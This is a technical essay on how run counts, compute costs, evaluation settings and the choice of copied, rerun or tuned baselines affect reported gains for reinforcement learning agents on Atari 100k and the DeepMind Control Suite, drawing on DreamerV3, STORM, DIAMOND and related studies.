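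A few runs also give a poor estimate of the noise. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is about 6% too low on average, and can easily be 40% too low. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, detecting a gain of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs, but a researcher whose pilot estimate was 40% too low would choose seven. The paper therefore recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. For many world-model agents, the recommended pilot alone would be four times the size of the usual published experiment.

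### What the runs cost

World-model agents, which practise inside a learned model, differ widely in how long a run takes. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained five of them, including TWISTER and Simulus, and recorded how long each took per game on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. The last two columns show those times multiplied by the number of runs in a full Atari 100k experiment.

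| Agent | Hours per run | 26 games, 5 runs each | 26 games, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 4–4.5 | 22–24 days | 1.2–1.3 years |
| STORM | 5–5.5 | 27–30 days | 1.5–1.6 years |
| TWISTER | 10–11 | 54–60 days | 3.0–3.3 years |
| Simulus | 23–25 | 125–135 days | 6.8–7.4 years |
| DIAMOND | 145–150 | 2.2 years | 43–45 years |

On the faster RTX 4090 card that Alonso and colleagues used for DIAMOND, five runs per game took 1.03 years, so 100 would take about 20 years. A laboratory with 100 such cards could finish in two and a half months, but few would use that much computing time for one row of a table. The sample-size rule also assumes that the baseline gets as many runs as the new agent, which can double the computing time.

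Agarwal and colleagues' Atari 100k study used 18,200 runs of three to five hours each, which took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of graphics card time in total. They note that in the long Atari setting, even five runs on each of 50 or more games take more than 1,000 days.

Lu and colleagues tested whether an agent's final world model is good enough to train a new agent from scratch. They ran four agents once on each of 26 games, leaving out DIAMOND because it needs too much compute. The new agents scored lower than the originals on 23 of the 26 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. If the new agents were just as good, results this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. One run per game was enough to show a large and widespread effect, but its size on any one game remains uncertain.

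### More runs or more tasks

With 130 runs per algorithm, a researcher gets the same standard error from 26 runs on each of five games as from five runs on each of 26, if every game has the same noise and the same gain. But real gains vary from game to game, and researchers usually want to know how an algorithm would do on games in general.

In the next table, the standard deviation is 0.10 both for the true gain across games and for the noise between runs. The last column treats the games as a random sample from a larger collection.

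| Games | Runs per game | Standard error for these games | Standard error for games in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| 26 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

Additional runs can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having tested only five games. For a general claim, adding games is therefore better than adding runs, as long as each game gets at least two runs. A single run gives no estimate of the noise.

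In experiments with sets of five, eight and 14 small environments, Jordan and colleagues found that using more environments reduced the uncertainty in the aggregate scores. They counted how many algorithms had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best one's. Separating algorithms with similar scores took many more runs, and identifying the best could take hundreds or thousands of runs per environment. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is strict, and checking the confidence interval of the difference instead would take about half as many runs. But even half of several hundred runs is far more than researchers use on Atari.

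Runs don't have to be spread evenly across games. In the earlier example with one very noisy game, a researcher could train 30 times on that game and four times on each of the others, for the same total of 130 runs. The standard error of the mean would fall from 0.027 to 0.017, and power would rise from 20% to 43%. This works for the mean because it averages the runs within each game first. The IQM pools all the runs, so unless the runs were weighted, the noisy game would count more than seven times as much as any other.

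Reusing existing baseline runs can also raise power. Agarwal and colleagues published all 100 runs per game for the agents in their Atari 100k study. In the idealised 26-game example, comparing five new runs per game with 100 existing baseline runs per game, instead of five, would raise power from 68% to about 92% without any more training. The comparison is only fair if the new agent was trained and scored under the same settings as the baseline.

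Sharing seeds saves far fewer runs. If paired runs have a correlation of r, pairing reduces the required number of runs by a fraction r. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number, but for agents with large neural networks the correlation is usually close to zero, as described earlier. Agarwal and colleagues add that a fixed set of seeds may happen to favour one algorithm. Pairing helps more in language research, where two models are compared on the same items and often agree.

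### Smaller suites

Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, looked for a few games that could stand in for all 57. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and took logarithms so that games with huge scores would not dominate. For every set of five games, they fitted a linear formula that predicts an algorithm's median score over the full suite, and they kept the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fit. Atari-10 adds five games.

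| Games | Typical error in the predicted median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 27.4% |
| Atari-5: Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix, Q*bert | 10.4% |
| Atari-10: the above plus Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, River Raid | 7.2% |
| Seven games from an early DQN paper | 38.9% |

The seven games from the DQN paper predicted the median less well than one carefully chosen game did, so subsets picked by habit or convenience may be poor predictors.

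An error of 7% or 10% is small when algorithms differ by a factor of two, but large compared with a 3% gain. Aitchison and colleagues list the true and predicted medians of five well-known agents, in percent of human performance. The true medians of IQN and Rainbow are 237 and 227, so IQN leads by 4%, but Atari-5 predicts 215 and 225, which puts Rainbow ahead. MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, has a true lead of 3% over the model-free Agent57, but Atari-5 predicts a lead of 15%. More runs on the five games would not correct either error, because both come from leaving out the other games.

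Aitchison and colleagues also prove that no subset score can reflect every improvement, because an algorithm that gets better only on an omitted game keeps the same score. They built the formulas from published results with the usual time limits per game, and advise against using them when the evaluation settings differ a lot. Atari 100k uses much shorter training, so it would need a similar check.

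A subset of games is more useful for developing an algorithm than for proving a small gain. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Atari-10 to develop changes that help the learning signal pass through large networks. They then tested the combined changes on all 57 games, with three runs of 200 million frames per game. The new agent beat the original on 90% of the games, with a median relative improvement of 83%. Three runs per game are plenty for a gain that large and widespread. Detecting a 3% gain would have required more runs even on all 57 games, and choosing the best of many variants on ten games would also add bias.

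### Stopping early

A researcher can also save runs by looking at the results in stages and stopping once they are clear. This requires a stricter significance threshold, because each look is another chance for a false positive. If two algorithms are equally good and the researcher tests at 0.05 after each of two equal batches of runs, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8%. With five looks, it is about 14%. Adding a few unplanned runs because a result is "almost significant" also raises the chance of a false positive.

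Sequential designs, which are common in medical trials, set the number of tests in advance and lower the significance threshold to compensate. With two tests, the Pocock method uses a threshold of 0.029 for each, which keeps the total false positive rate at 5%. In the idealised 26-game example, a researcher could train each algorithm five times per game, test, and add five more runs per game only if the result was not significant. With a true gain of 0.03, the experiment would stop after the first batch about 60% of the time. Overall power would be about 90% with an average of seven runs per game, compared with the nine that a design with a fixed number of runs needs for the same power.

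The saving is modest, and if the new algorithm isn't better, the experiment almost always uses all ten runs unless the researcher also sets a rule for giving up early. A paper that uses a sequential design should state how many looks at the data it planned, since readers can't otherwise tell a planned second batch from an improvised one. When the experiment stops early, the estimated difference tends to be too large, for the same reason that it tends to be too large in small experiments with significant results.

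### Faster simulators and different questions

Faster simulators make runs much shorter only if simulation takes up much of the computing time. Aitchison and colleagues note that optimised versions of the Atari software, including one that runs on graphics cards, save little time because training the agent takes much more computation than running the game. World-model agents on Atari 100k gain even less. DIAMOND, for example, uses few real frames and spends its computing time training networks and generating images. Some newer model-free agents are designed in ways that let them gain more from fast simulators. PQN, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues used, collects data from many copies of a game in parallel and has no replay buffer.

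Simpler environments also reduce the computation needed for training. MinAtar, for example, replaces the screen images of a few Atari-like games with a map of objects. Researchers can do many more runs on it, but Aitchison and colleagues point out that using it means retraining the older algorithms for comparison and losing the part of the task that involves vision. A gain on MinAtar would be weak evidence about an agent like DIAMOND, whose main idea is to predict images in detail.

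Jordan and colleagues conclude that reliable benchmarking takes too much computation for most research and should not be the only evidence for a new idea. They surveyed 144 experimental reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 91% used benchmarks, while only 35% included experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works. Such experiments can take far less computation. In one, they trained agents 100 times in a small maze with two goals and measured how close each agent came to the best possible behaviour from every position, not just the start. Letting agents begin some episodes in rarely visited places improved their behaviour across much more of the maze.

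This approach asks a different question, one that can be answered with little compute, but it does not make a 3% gain any easier to detect. Benchmark results then serve as a check that the idea also works at scale. For environments that need so much compute that a laboratory can do only one run, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing the agent partway through training, continuing briefly with one exploration method, then returning to the saved state and trying another.

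## Evaluation settings that change the score

More runs make an average more precise, but they don't correct for scoring two algorithms by different rules. Atari 100k fixes the games and the amount of experience but leaves many other settings open, and some of them change scores by far more than 3%.

### Final or best checkpoint

Most papers report how well an agent plays at the end of training. Others evaluate the agent several times during training and report the best result. The CURL paper did this for its model-free agent on Atari 100k, with ten evaluations per run.

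The highest of several noisy numbers is too high on average. Suppose an agent's true average score stays at 100 throughout ten evaluations, and each evaluation has a standard deviation of 10. The best of the ten will average about 115, although the agent never improved. (The bias is smaller when scores are still climbing steeply, because the early evaluations then have little chance of being the best.)

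When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, DER's results were far above those published for CURL. CURL had looked better only because its developers used the more generous scoring rule. When both were scored by the same rule, 100 runs per game strongly favoured DER.

SUNRISE, which trains a group of agents together, had a different advantage. Its developers tried eight configurations on each game, with three runs each, and reported the best one. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER by varying a dummy setting that had no effect, so the best of the eight groups of three runs was better only by chance. This selection explained much of SUNRISE's gain over DER. If the standard deviation between runs is 30% of the average score, the best of eight such groups will be about 25% too high on average.

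Agarwal and colleagues argue that training an agent ten times and keeping the best copy is a different algorithm from training it once, and that the best of ten runs is only a single result from that algorithm. They are answering the defence that reporting the best run is reasonable because a user could also train ten agents and keep the best. A fair test would repeat the whole ten-run procedure several times, for both the new method and the baseline.

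### Evaluation episodes, random actions and temperature

The number of evaluation episodes differs a lot between papers. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used 32 per run for EfficientZero, while *Simple, Good, Fast* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2025) used 100 for SGF, a world-model agent without a recurrent network or transformer. More episodes reduce noise without changing the expected score, unless the researcher then picks the best checkpoint. In the example above, if all the noise came from the episodes, four times as many would cut the bias from 15 points to about 8.

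DreamerV3 had no separate evaluation episodes on Atari 100k, so its scores reflect any exploration the agent was still doing. There may also be few episodes to average, because fewer than four games fit into the whole training budget if each lasts 30 minutes (108,000 frames).

Many agents also take some random actions during evaluation, usually 0.1% of the time, but 5% in the original DrQ code. An agent makes about 15 decisions per second of play, so on average it takes a random action every 67 seconds at 0.1% and every 1.3 seconds at 5%. This can matter a lot in a game where one wrong move is fatal. DrQ(ε), the version of DrQ with standard settings, also explores less by the end of training, so a gap between the two versions does not measure the effect of evaluation alone.

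Other agents draw each action from a set of probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour the most likely action. The agent raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If it gives "up" a probability of 60% and "down" 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%. At 0.01, the agent practically always goes up.

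Robine and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 with 1% random actions, but lowered the temperature to 0.01 on Freeway. Both choices follow IRIS, an earlier world-model agent built on a transformer. In Freeway, a chicken scores only when it reaches the far side of a busy road, and an agent that wavers between up and down will rarely get it across.

### Lives, randomness and frames

Many Atari games give the player several lives. Researchers can end the training episode whenever the agent loses a life, which teaches it that no more reward will follow and so makes it more careful. The final score should still cover all the lives. Castro trained DQN with and without this setting, using five runs per game, and found that it can have a large effect on scores. Gymnasium and Dopamine leave it off by default, while Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL turn it on and also press the fire button at the start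 of games that wait for it.

Castro also found large effects from changing the frame skip (how many frames each action lasts) and frame stacking (how many recent images the agent sees at once). Both are usually set to 4, so the agent sees about a quarter of a second of play. Stacking helps because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Without it, SGF failed completely on Boxing and Breakout but lost little on Kung Fu Master. Robine and colleagues suggest that the loss was small there because the enemies face the way they walk.

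Frame skip also changes how many decisions an agent makes within a training budget. The first Atari experiments used a skip of 5, which turns 200 million frames into 40 million decisions, compared with 50 million at a skip of 4. Time limits are also ambiguous because they can be counted in frames or decisions. Castro gives the emulator's default limit as 108,000 frames per episode, or 30 minutes, while Hafner and colleagues give the maximum as 432,000 frames, which is 108,000 decisions of four frames each. An agent that can survive indefinitely could collect about four times as many points under the longer limit.

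The original Atari console has no randomness, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Researchers have added randomness in several ways:

- **No-op starts:** the game begins after a random number of steps, usually up to 30, in which the agent does nothing.
- **Sticky actions:** the emulator repeats the previous action, by default with a probability of 25%.
- **Random frame skip:** each action lasts a random number of frames.

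EfficientZero averaged exactly 21.8 on Freeway in each of its three runs, and so did three versions with a component removed. All of these agents were probably playing the same fixed moves, such as always walking forward, which can happen when a game has too little randomness.

Sticky actions have had mixed effects. MuZero's median over 57 games was 742% of human performance without them and 693% in a reimplementation that used them, while the mean hardly changed (2,184% and 2,188%). Scores on individual games changed much more, falling from 104,527 to 0 on Wizard of Wor and rising from about 0 to 58,115 on Zaxxon. Agarwal and colleagues note that they had only one MuZero run per game, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

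The emulator's default settings may not reproduce the Atari 100k benchmark. They turn on sticky actions, but Robine and colleagues describe all 26 games as deterministic.

*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) added stronger kinds of randomness to four Atari games and trained DreamerV3 and STORM three times on each version. In one version of Breakout, the ball had a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it, and performance fell to 15% of its usual level. STORM led DreamerV3 by 86.2 to 84.2 on the standard version of Boxing, but DreamerV3 was ahead on several of the modified versions, so a 2% lead on one version of a game is weak evidence of which agent is better on another.

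Among other changes, Barsainyan and colleagues hid the score and clock in Boxing, and DreamerV3's score rose by 3%, from 84.2 to 86.9. They suggest that removing unnecessary details made the game easier to learn. If their ± figures are standard deviations, Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the gain may also be due to chance.

### Look-ahead search and extra training

Atari 100k limits how much an agent can play but not how much it can compute. EfficientZero runs 50 simulations with its learned model before each move, while DreamerV3 chooses its actions without search. In an experiment where MuZero learned from recorded Atari games, choosing moves by search gave a mean score 38% higher than using the network alone. A search-based agent may therefore score higher because it does more computation before each move, rather than because it learned more from the same experience.

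Training can also continue after the agent stops playing. Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero for 120,000 steps but collected data only during the first 100,000. For the last 20,000 steps, they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a tenth.

Their results allow a rough estimate of the effect of the longer training, because they trained the same agent for only 100,000 steps in some of their component tests. On the eight games in those tests, the mean human-normalised score was 3.03, while the main results averaged 3.70, or 22% higher. The longer training gave higher scores on six of the eight games. The largest change was on Asterix, from 6,219 to 25,558. The three main runs on that game ranged from 15,031 to 43,220, so run-to-run variation could explain some of the difference, but even the lowest was more than twice the score from the shorter training.

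The amount of training per step of experience varies even more between agents. The settings that Hafner and colleagues list imply that DreamerV3 updates its networks about 12,500 times in an Atari 100k run, each time on 1,024 time steps of stored play. EfficientZero makes 120,000 updates, each on 256 positions.

### Six protocols side by side

Hafner and colleagues published a table of the settings used for six agents' Atari 100k results. TWM is a transformer-based world model. Scores are percentages of human performance.

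| | SimPLe | EfficientZero | SPR | IRIS | TWM | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 33 | 190 | 62 | 105 | 96 | 125 |
| Median score | 13 | 109 | 40 | 29 | 51 | 49 |
| Searches ahead when acting | | yes | | | | |
| Uses lost lives in training | | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Restarts games early | | yes | | yes | | |
| Higher image resolution | | yes | yes | | | |
| Special setting for one game | | | | yes | | |
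| Separate evaluation episodes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |

No two agents in the table use the same protocol. EfficientZero restarts games early, which gives it more varied experience from the same number of frames, and Hafner and colleagues say this makes its score hard to compare with the others. For DreamerV3, they used the game settings from the original Atari 100k paper.

IRIS uses a special exploration strength on Freeway. It scored 31 there, slightly above the human reference of 30, while DreamerV3 scored 0. With 26 games, a score of 31 on Freeway adds 0.04 to the mean human-normalized score. Matching IRIS on this one game would have raised DreamerV3's mean from 1.25 to 1.29, a gain of 3%. Without the special setting, IRIS might have scored close to 0 on Freeway, which would have lowered its mean from 1.05 to about 1.01.

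Most of the differences in the table probably favour the other agents, so DreamerV3's lead over IRIS and TWM in mean score may understate its advantage. But the table doesn't show how much each setting affects the score. Measuring that would require retraining the agents with one setting changed at a time, and even reruns with nominally equal settings can give different scores.

### Reference scores

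The random and human scores used for normalising also vary between papers, as Hafner and colleagues point out. For Video Pinball, they give a score of 16,257 for random play and 17,668 for the human, a difference of only 1,411 points. The published MuZero results with sticky actions use the same human score but 0 for random play.

MuZero scored 775,304 on Video Pinball. Its normalised score is 538 with the first pair of reference scores and 44 with the second. This difference on one game changes MuZero's mean over all 57 games from 3,054% to 2,188%, with the same raw scores. DreamerV3's lead over MuZero by the mean is 11% with Hafner and colleagues' reference scores, but would be 6% with random play at 0 on Video Pinball. The medians do not change.

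### Settings in the Control Suite

DeepMind Control Suite results depend on which tasks a paper includes. Agarwal and colleagues describe a common benchmark that reports results on six tasks after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Hafner and colleagues used 20 tasks with image input. With state input, they left out two of these, both involving a four-legged robot, because earlier papers had no baseline scores for them.

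The usual six tasks are Ball in Cup Catch, Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Finger Spin, Reacher Easy and Walker Walk. In Hafner and colleagues' results with image inputs after a million steps, DreamerV3 averages 862 on these six and DrQ-v2 averages 847, a lead of less than 2%. On all 20 tasks, DreamerV3 averages 786 and DrQ-v2 averages 705, a lead of 11%. Much of the difference comes from tasks such as Finger Turn Hard, where DreamerV3 scores 904 and DrQ-v2 scores 247.

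Researchers can also add tasks that suit their method. Mete and colleagues report one of their main gains on Acrobot Swingup Sparse, which rarely gives any reward. This is a sensible test for an agent built to explore, but the task is in neither of Hafner and colleagues' lists, so an average that includes it is not comparable with the published DreamerV3 average.

Different step budgets can hide the effect of the input type. On the 18 tasks that appear in both the image and state lists, DreamerV3 averages 794 from images and 754 from state, even though images should be harder to learn from than exact positions and speeds. The image runs had twice as many steps.

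With an action repeat of two, an agent whose budget is counted in decisions instead of time steps would get twice as much experience for the same reported number of steps. Repeating actions also makes control coarser, because the agent cannot correct a movement until the repeat ends.

Developers may also tune an agent's settings for short training runs. For the first Dreamer agent, Agarwal and colleagues used results from a version tuned to learn quickly, with higher learning rates and shorter imagined sequences than the version in the original paper. A score at 100,000 steps therefore depends on both the algorithm and how well its settings were adapted to that amount of training.

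### Length of training

Some Atari papers use neither of the two standard budgets. Castro lists experiments of 4, 40 and 100 million frames, and attributes most of these choices to computing costs. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that rankings at 200 million frames do not carry over to Atari 100k, and that many researchers wrongly assumed they did when choosing baselines.

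Korkmaz trained DQN and six of its successors on Atari 100k. C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, and agents of this type scored highest at 200 million frames. The simpler "dueling" agent from 2016 separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action would improve on it. The table shows human-normalised scores.

| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
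|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

IQN, one of the agents that learn the whole distribution of returns, comes sixth of seven by every measure here. The dueling agent's median is more than twice as high as any other agent's, but Double DQN and C51 have higher means.

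Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason why rankings might reverse. Regret is the total reward that an agent loses, compared with perfect play, while it learns. For a simplified class of problems, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over K episodes grows roughly like

d × √K + √d × I × K

where d is the number of features the model uses and I is the error that remains even with unlimited data. A larger model has a higher d but usually a lower I. Suppose a small model has d = 10 and I = 0.05, and a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.001 (invented numbers). After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives about 2,600 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million episodes, it gives about 168,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now ahead.

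The proof covers worst-case problems and models much simpler than neural networks. It shows that rankings can reverse, but not which Atari agents will swap ranks. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

The assumption has affected published gains. DrQ uses the dueling design, but the DrQ paper compared it with DER and OTR, two versions of Rainbow, and reported an 82% gain over DER. Korkmaz trained the dueling agent with DrQ's settings and found that DrQ's published score was only 11% higher than the dueling agent's. Most of the reported gain came from comparing DrQ with a baseline that was weak at this budget.

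Korkmaz also criticises the benchmark itself. The 26 games in Atari 100k are ones where SimPLe (the agent introduced with the benchmark) or Rainbow did well, so the selection may favour some types of agent over others.

Training an agent beyond the benchmark's budget is a partial safeguard. According to Castro, BBF's developers did this to check that their agent kept improving and was not suited only to 100,000 steps.

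## Copied, rerun and retuned baselines

Nearly every claimed gain compares a new algorithm with a baseline that someone else designed. Researchers get the baseline's score in one of three ways:

- They copy it from the paper that introduced the baseline.
- They run the baseline's code again, usually with its default settings.
- They tune the baseline, searching for good settings as thoroughly as they did for their own algorithm.

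Training time affects whether researchers copy or rerun a baseline. Mete and colleagues needed 115 minutes to train DreamerV3 on one Atari 100k game with an RTX 4090, so five runs on each of 26 games would take about ten days. The same experiment with DIAMOND takes about a year on that card, which is a strong reason to copy DIAMOND's scores.

Many papers mix copied and rerun baselines. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* ran DreamerV3's code ten times per control task, adjusting it to match the paper's own evaluation, but copied DreamerV3's Atari scores. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) takes the same approach. Its PPO scores come from the default settings of one software library, and its DQN and Rainbow scores come from the results of another. Neighbouring columns in a results table can therefore differ in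 evaluation protocol, number of runs and amount of tuning.

Copied scores also tend to appear without uncertainty intervals. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces a model-free agent of the same name, gives 95% intervals for the agents its researchers ran on Atari 100k, but none for DreamerV3, whose scores they copied. On Alien, the new agent averaged 1,183, with an interval from 951 to 1,480, and DreamerV3 averaged 1,118. DreamerV3's score is an average of five runs too, and it looks exact only because the table gives no interval for it.

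### Six sets of scores for DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a common baseline on Atari 100k, but its reported scores there vary a lot by source. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) give one set of scores copied from the DreamerV3 paper and another from their own lightweight configuration. Their agent, OC-STORM, extends STORM with information about the objects on the screen. In *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities*, Meo, Lică and colleagues (2024) reran DreamerV3 as a baseline for GIT-STORM, which changes how STORM predicts the next code. Mete and Lu also led reruns of DreamerV3.

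| | Current paper | Copied by Zhang and colleagues | Rerun by Meo and colleagues | Rerun by Zhang and colleagues | Rerun by Mete and colleagues | Rerun by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,118 | 1,278 | 804 | 789 | 821 | 885 |
| Bank Heist | 398 | 422 | 752 | 812 | 79 | 145.5 |
| Frostbite | 3,377 | 3,914 | 1,124 | 272 | 1,117 | 250.5 |
| Gopher | 2,160 | 2,252 | 4,358 | 4,752 | 1,356 | 1,101 |
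| Pong | −4 | −5 | 19 | 8 | −5.6 | −5.5 |
| Up N Down | 46,910 | 49,456 | 7,274 | 5,009 | 24,954 | 9,050.5 |
| Mean, 26 games | 125% | 128% | 104% | 107% | 97% | 81% |
| Median, 26 games | 49% | 49% | 49% | 33% | 23% | 38% |

(The 81% and the last two medians are calculations from the per-game scores.)

A change in one game's score can shift the mean by as much as many claimed gains. On Bank Heist, random play scores 14 and the human reference is 753. The 752 in Meo's rerun becomes a normalised score of (752 − 14) / (753 − 14) = 1.00, and the 145.5 in Lu's rerun becomes 0.18. Averaged over 26 games, that difference of 0.82 changes the mean by 0.03, or about 2.5% of DreamerV3's published mean. The effect is larger on Up N Down, where the published score is 46,910 and Lu's is 9,050.5. That difference accounts for 0.13 of the 0.44 gap between the published mean and Lu's.

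Luck explains part of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues trained DreamerV3 once per game. Their result for Bank Heist is 145.5 ± 23.5, where 23.5 is the standard deviation over 20 episodes from that one run. Bank Heist scores also vary a lot between training runs. In the *NASDAQ* results, five runs of SPR averaged 180 on the game, with an interval from 34 to 432.

The scores fall into two groups, so luck probably doesn't explain all the differences. The reruns by Meo and Zhang have positive scores on Pong, over 4,000 on Gopher and at least 750 on Bank Heist. The other four columns have negative scores on Pong, at most 2,252 on Gopher and at most 422 on Bank Heist. Different versions of DreamerV3 could explain this pattern, and the Pong results below support that explanation.

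The published scores have changed too. Zhang and colleagues describe their copied column as the original data from the DreamerV3 paper, but it differs from the current paper on 24 of the 26 games, so it probably comes from an earlier version. *NASDAQ* also copies DreamerV3's scores, but uses the current ones. As a result, the two papers' DreamerV3 baselines on Alien differ by 14%.

Some agents are easier to reproduce. Lu and colleagues also reran Simulus once per game and came within 10% of the published scores on 15 of the 26 games, compared with four for DreamerV3. For TWISTER, the largest gap was on Gopher, where they scored 1,817 and the published score is 22,234. This gap alone would change TWISTER's mean by 0.36.

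### The Pong discrepancy

GitHub user rsun0 reported in *Atari100k Pong settings* that the newer version of the official DreamerV3 code scored −21 on Pong, the worst possible score, with each of five seeds. The agent did not seem to move. The 2023 version of the code scored 18 on average, which matched the 2023 version of the paper.

The 2023 version of the DreamerV3 paper reports a score of 18 on Pong, and the current version reports −4. The reruns by Mete and Lu scored −5.6 and −5.5, close to the current score, while Meo's 19 is close to the 2023 score. Replacing 18 with −4 lowers the normalised score on Pong by 0.62 and the mean over 26 games by 0.024. A new agent that scores 18 on Pong would beat the current score by a wide margin but only tie with the 2023 one.

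The −21 is harder to explain. Five runs at the minimum score are unlikely to be chance if the newer code normally scores around −5. The agents in the other reruns did not fail outright. Lu's single agent scored −5.5 with a standard deviation of 3.3 over its episodes, so it usually lost but won many points. A difference in settings or software seems more likely than chance, but the GitHub issue does not identify one.

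rsun0 did find that the paper and the code disagree about the train ratio. This is the number of stored time steps the agent trains on for each new step it collects. The paper gives 128 for Atari 100k, but the default in the code is 256. A ratio of 128 gives 12,500 updates in an Atari 100k run, and a ratio of 256 gives 25,000. Lu and colleagues used 256, so their agent made twice as many updates as the paper describes.

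Neither changing the ratio to 128 nor using a smaller network helped on Pong. According to the issue, the 2023 paper used a ratio of 1,024. If its developers counted in the same way, the 2023 agent made 100,000 updates, eight times as many as the current paper's agent. This may be why it played Pong better, but rsun0 does not list a test of the newer code with a ratio of 1,024.

The newer code matched the paper on Alien, Amidar, Assault and Boxing, but not on Asterix, Battle Zone or Up N Down. A researcher who checked a rerun on only those first four games would have concluded that the code reproduced the paper's results.

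It helps to record the exact version of a baseline's code. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives the commit, an identifier for one saved state of the code, for each rerun baseline. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* links only to the DreamerV3 repository, whose contents can change.

### When the baseline decides the winner

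GIT-STORM's mean human-normalized score on Atari 100k is 112.6%, and Meo and colleagues conclude that it outperforms DreamerV3. Its score is 8% higher than DreamerV3's in their own rerun and 38% higher than in Lu's rerun, but 10% lower than in DreamerV3's current paper. OC-STORM's mean of 134.8% is 5% higher than the DreamerV3 mean that Zhang and colleagues copied and 26% higher than the one they produced themselves.

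The choice of baseline can also reverse the ranking of two older agents. The first row of the next table gives the published mean scores of DreamerV3 and STORM, with STORM's taken from the comparison by Alonso and colleagues. The other rows give mean scores from groups that reran both agents.

| Scores from | DreamerV3 | STORM | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | 125% | 127% | STORM, by 2 points |
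| Zhang and colleagues | 107% | 114% | STORM, by 8 points |
| Meo and colleagues | 104% | 95% | DreamerV3, by 9 points |
| Mete and colleagues | 97% | 76% | DreamerV3, by 22 points |
| Lu and colleagues | 81% | 103% | STORM, by 22 points |

(STORM's 103% in the last row is again a calculation from the per-game scores, and the last column uses unrounded means.)

None of the four reruns reached STORM's published mean, even though STORM's first author led one of them. Freeway explains a small part of the gap, about four percentage points of the mean. STORM's published score on that game is 34, while all four reruns scored 0 or close to it. According to Meo and colleagues, STORM's developers used recorded demonstrations to get a positive score there.

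A weak rerun of a baseline can make a modest improvement look like progress. Mete and colleagues added an exploration method to STORM, which raised its mean score in their own runs from 75.9% to 80.7%. The improved agent scores 6% higher than their rerun of STORM but 36% lower than the published one. Their experiment can still show that the change helps, but not that the improved agent beats the published STORM.

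Scores on the DeepMind Control Suite also change between implementations of the same algorithm. *StarWM* (2026), which presents a world-model agent designed to ignore distracting backgrounds, reports two sets of DreamerV3 scores for tasks with clean backgrounds. Its researchers copied one set from the original DreamerV3 paper and produced the other by running a popular reimplementation in a different framework, PyTorch, three times per task.

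| Task | Copied DreamerV3 | Rerun DreamerV3 | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 975 | 965 | 948 |
| Cartpole | 843 | 840 | 864 |
| Cheetah Run | 846 | 895 | 763 |
| Finger Spin | 886 | 555 | 559 |
| Walker Run | 797 | 750 | 687 |
| Walker Walk | 966 | 954 | 944 |
| Mean | 886 | 826 | 794 |

The new agent's average is 10% below the copied DreamerV3 average and 4% below the rerun average. Almost all of the gap between the two DreamerV3 averages comes from Finger Spin, where the copied score is 886 and the rerun score is 555. The rerun score is close to the 589 that DreamerV3's current paper gives for image input after a million steps, so the gap is weak evidence of a bug in the reimplementation. The copied score probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, although the training budgets may also differ.

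A gain on Finger Spin is easier to show against a baseline score of 555 than against one of 886. *StarWM* publishes both columns, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

### Tuned baselines

Before training, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, network size and number of updates per step. Good values depend on the task and the amount of training. Researchers usually try many values for their new algorithm, but often leave the baseline with the values its developers chose for another purpose.

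Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and each one's true score varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 5%. Trying 20 settings at random and keeping the best would raise the score by about 9% on average. If only the new algorithm is tuned this way, it will appear about 9% better. The tuned version will still score higher when the experiment is repeated, but the gain comes from the search rather than the new idea. The same search would have improved the baseline equally.

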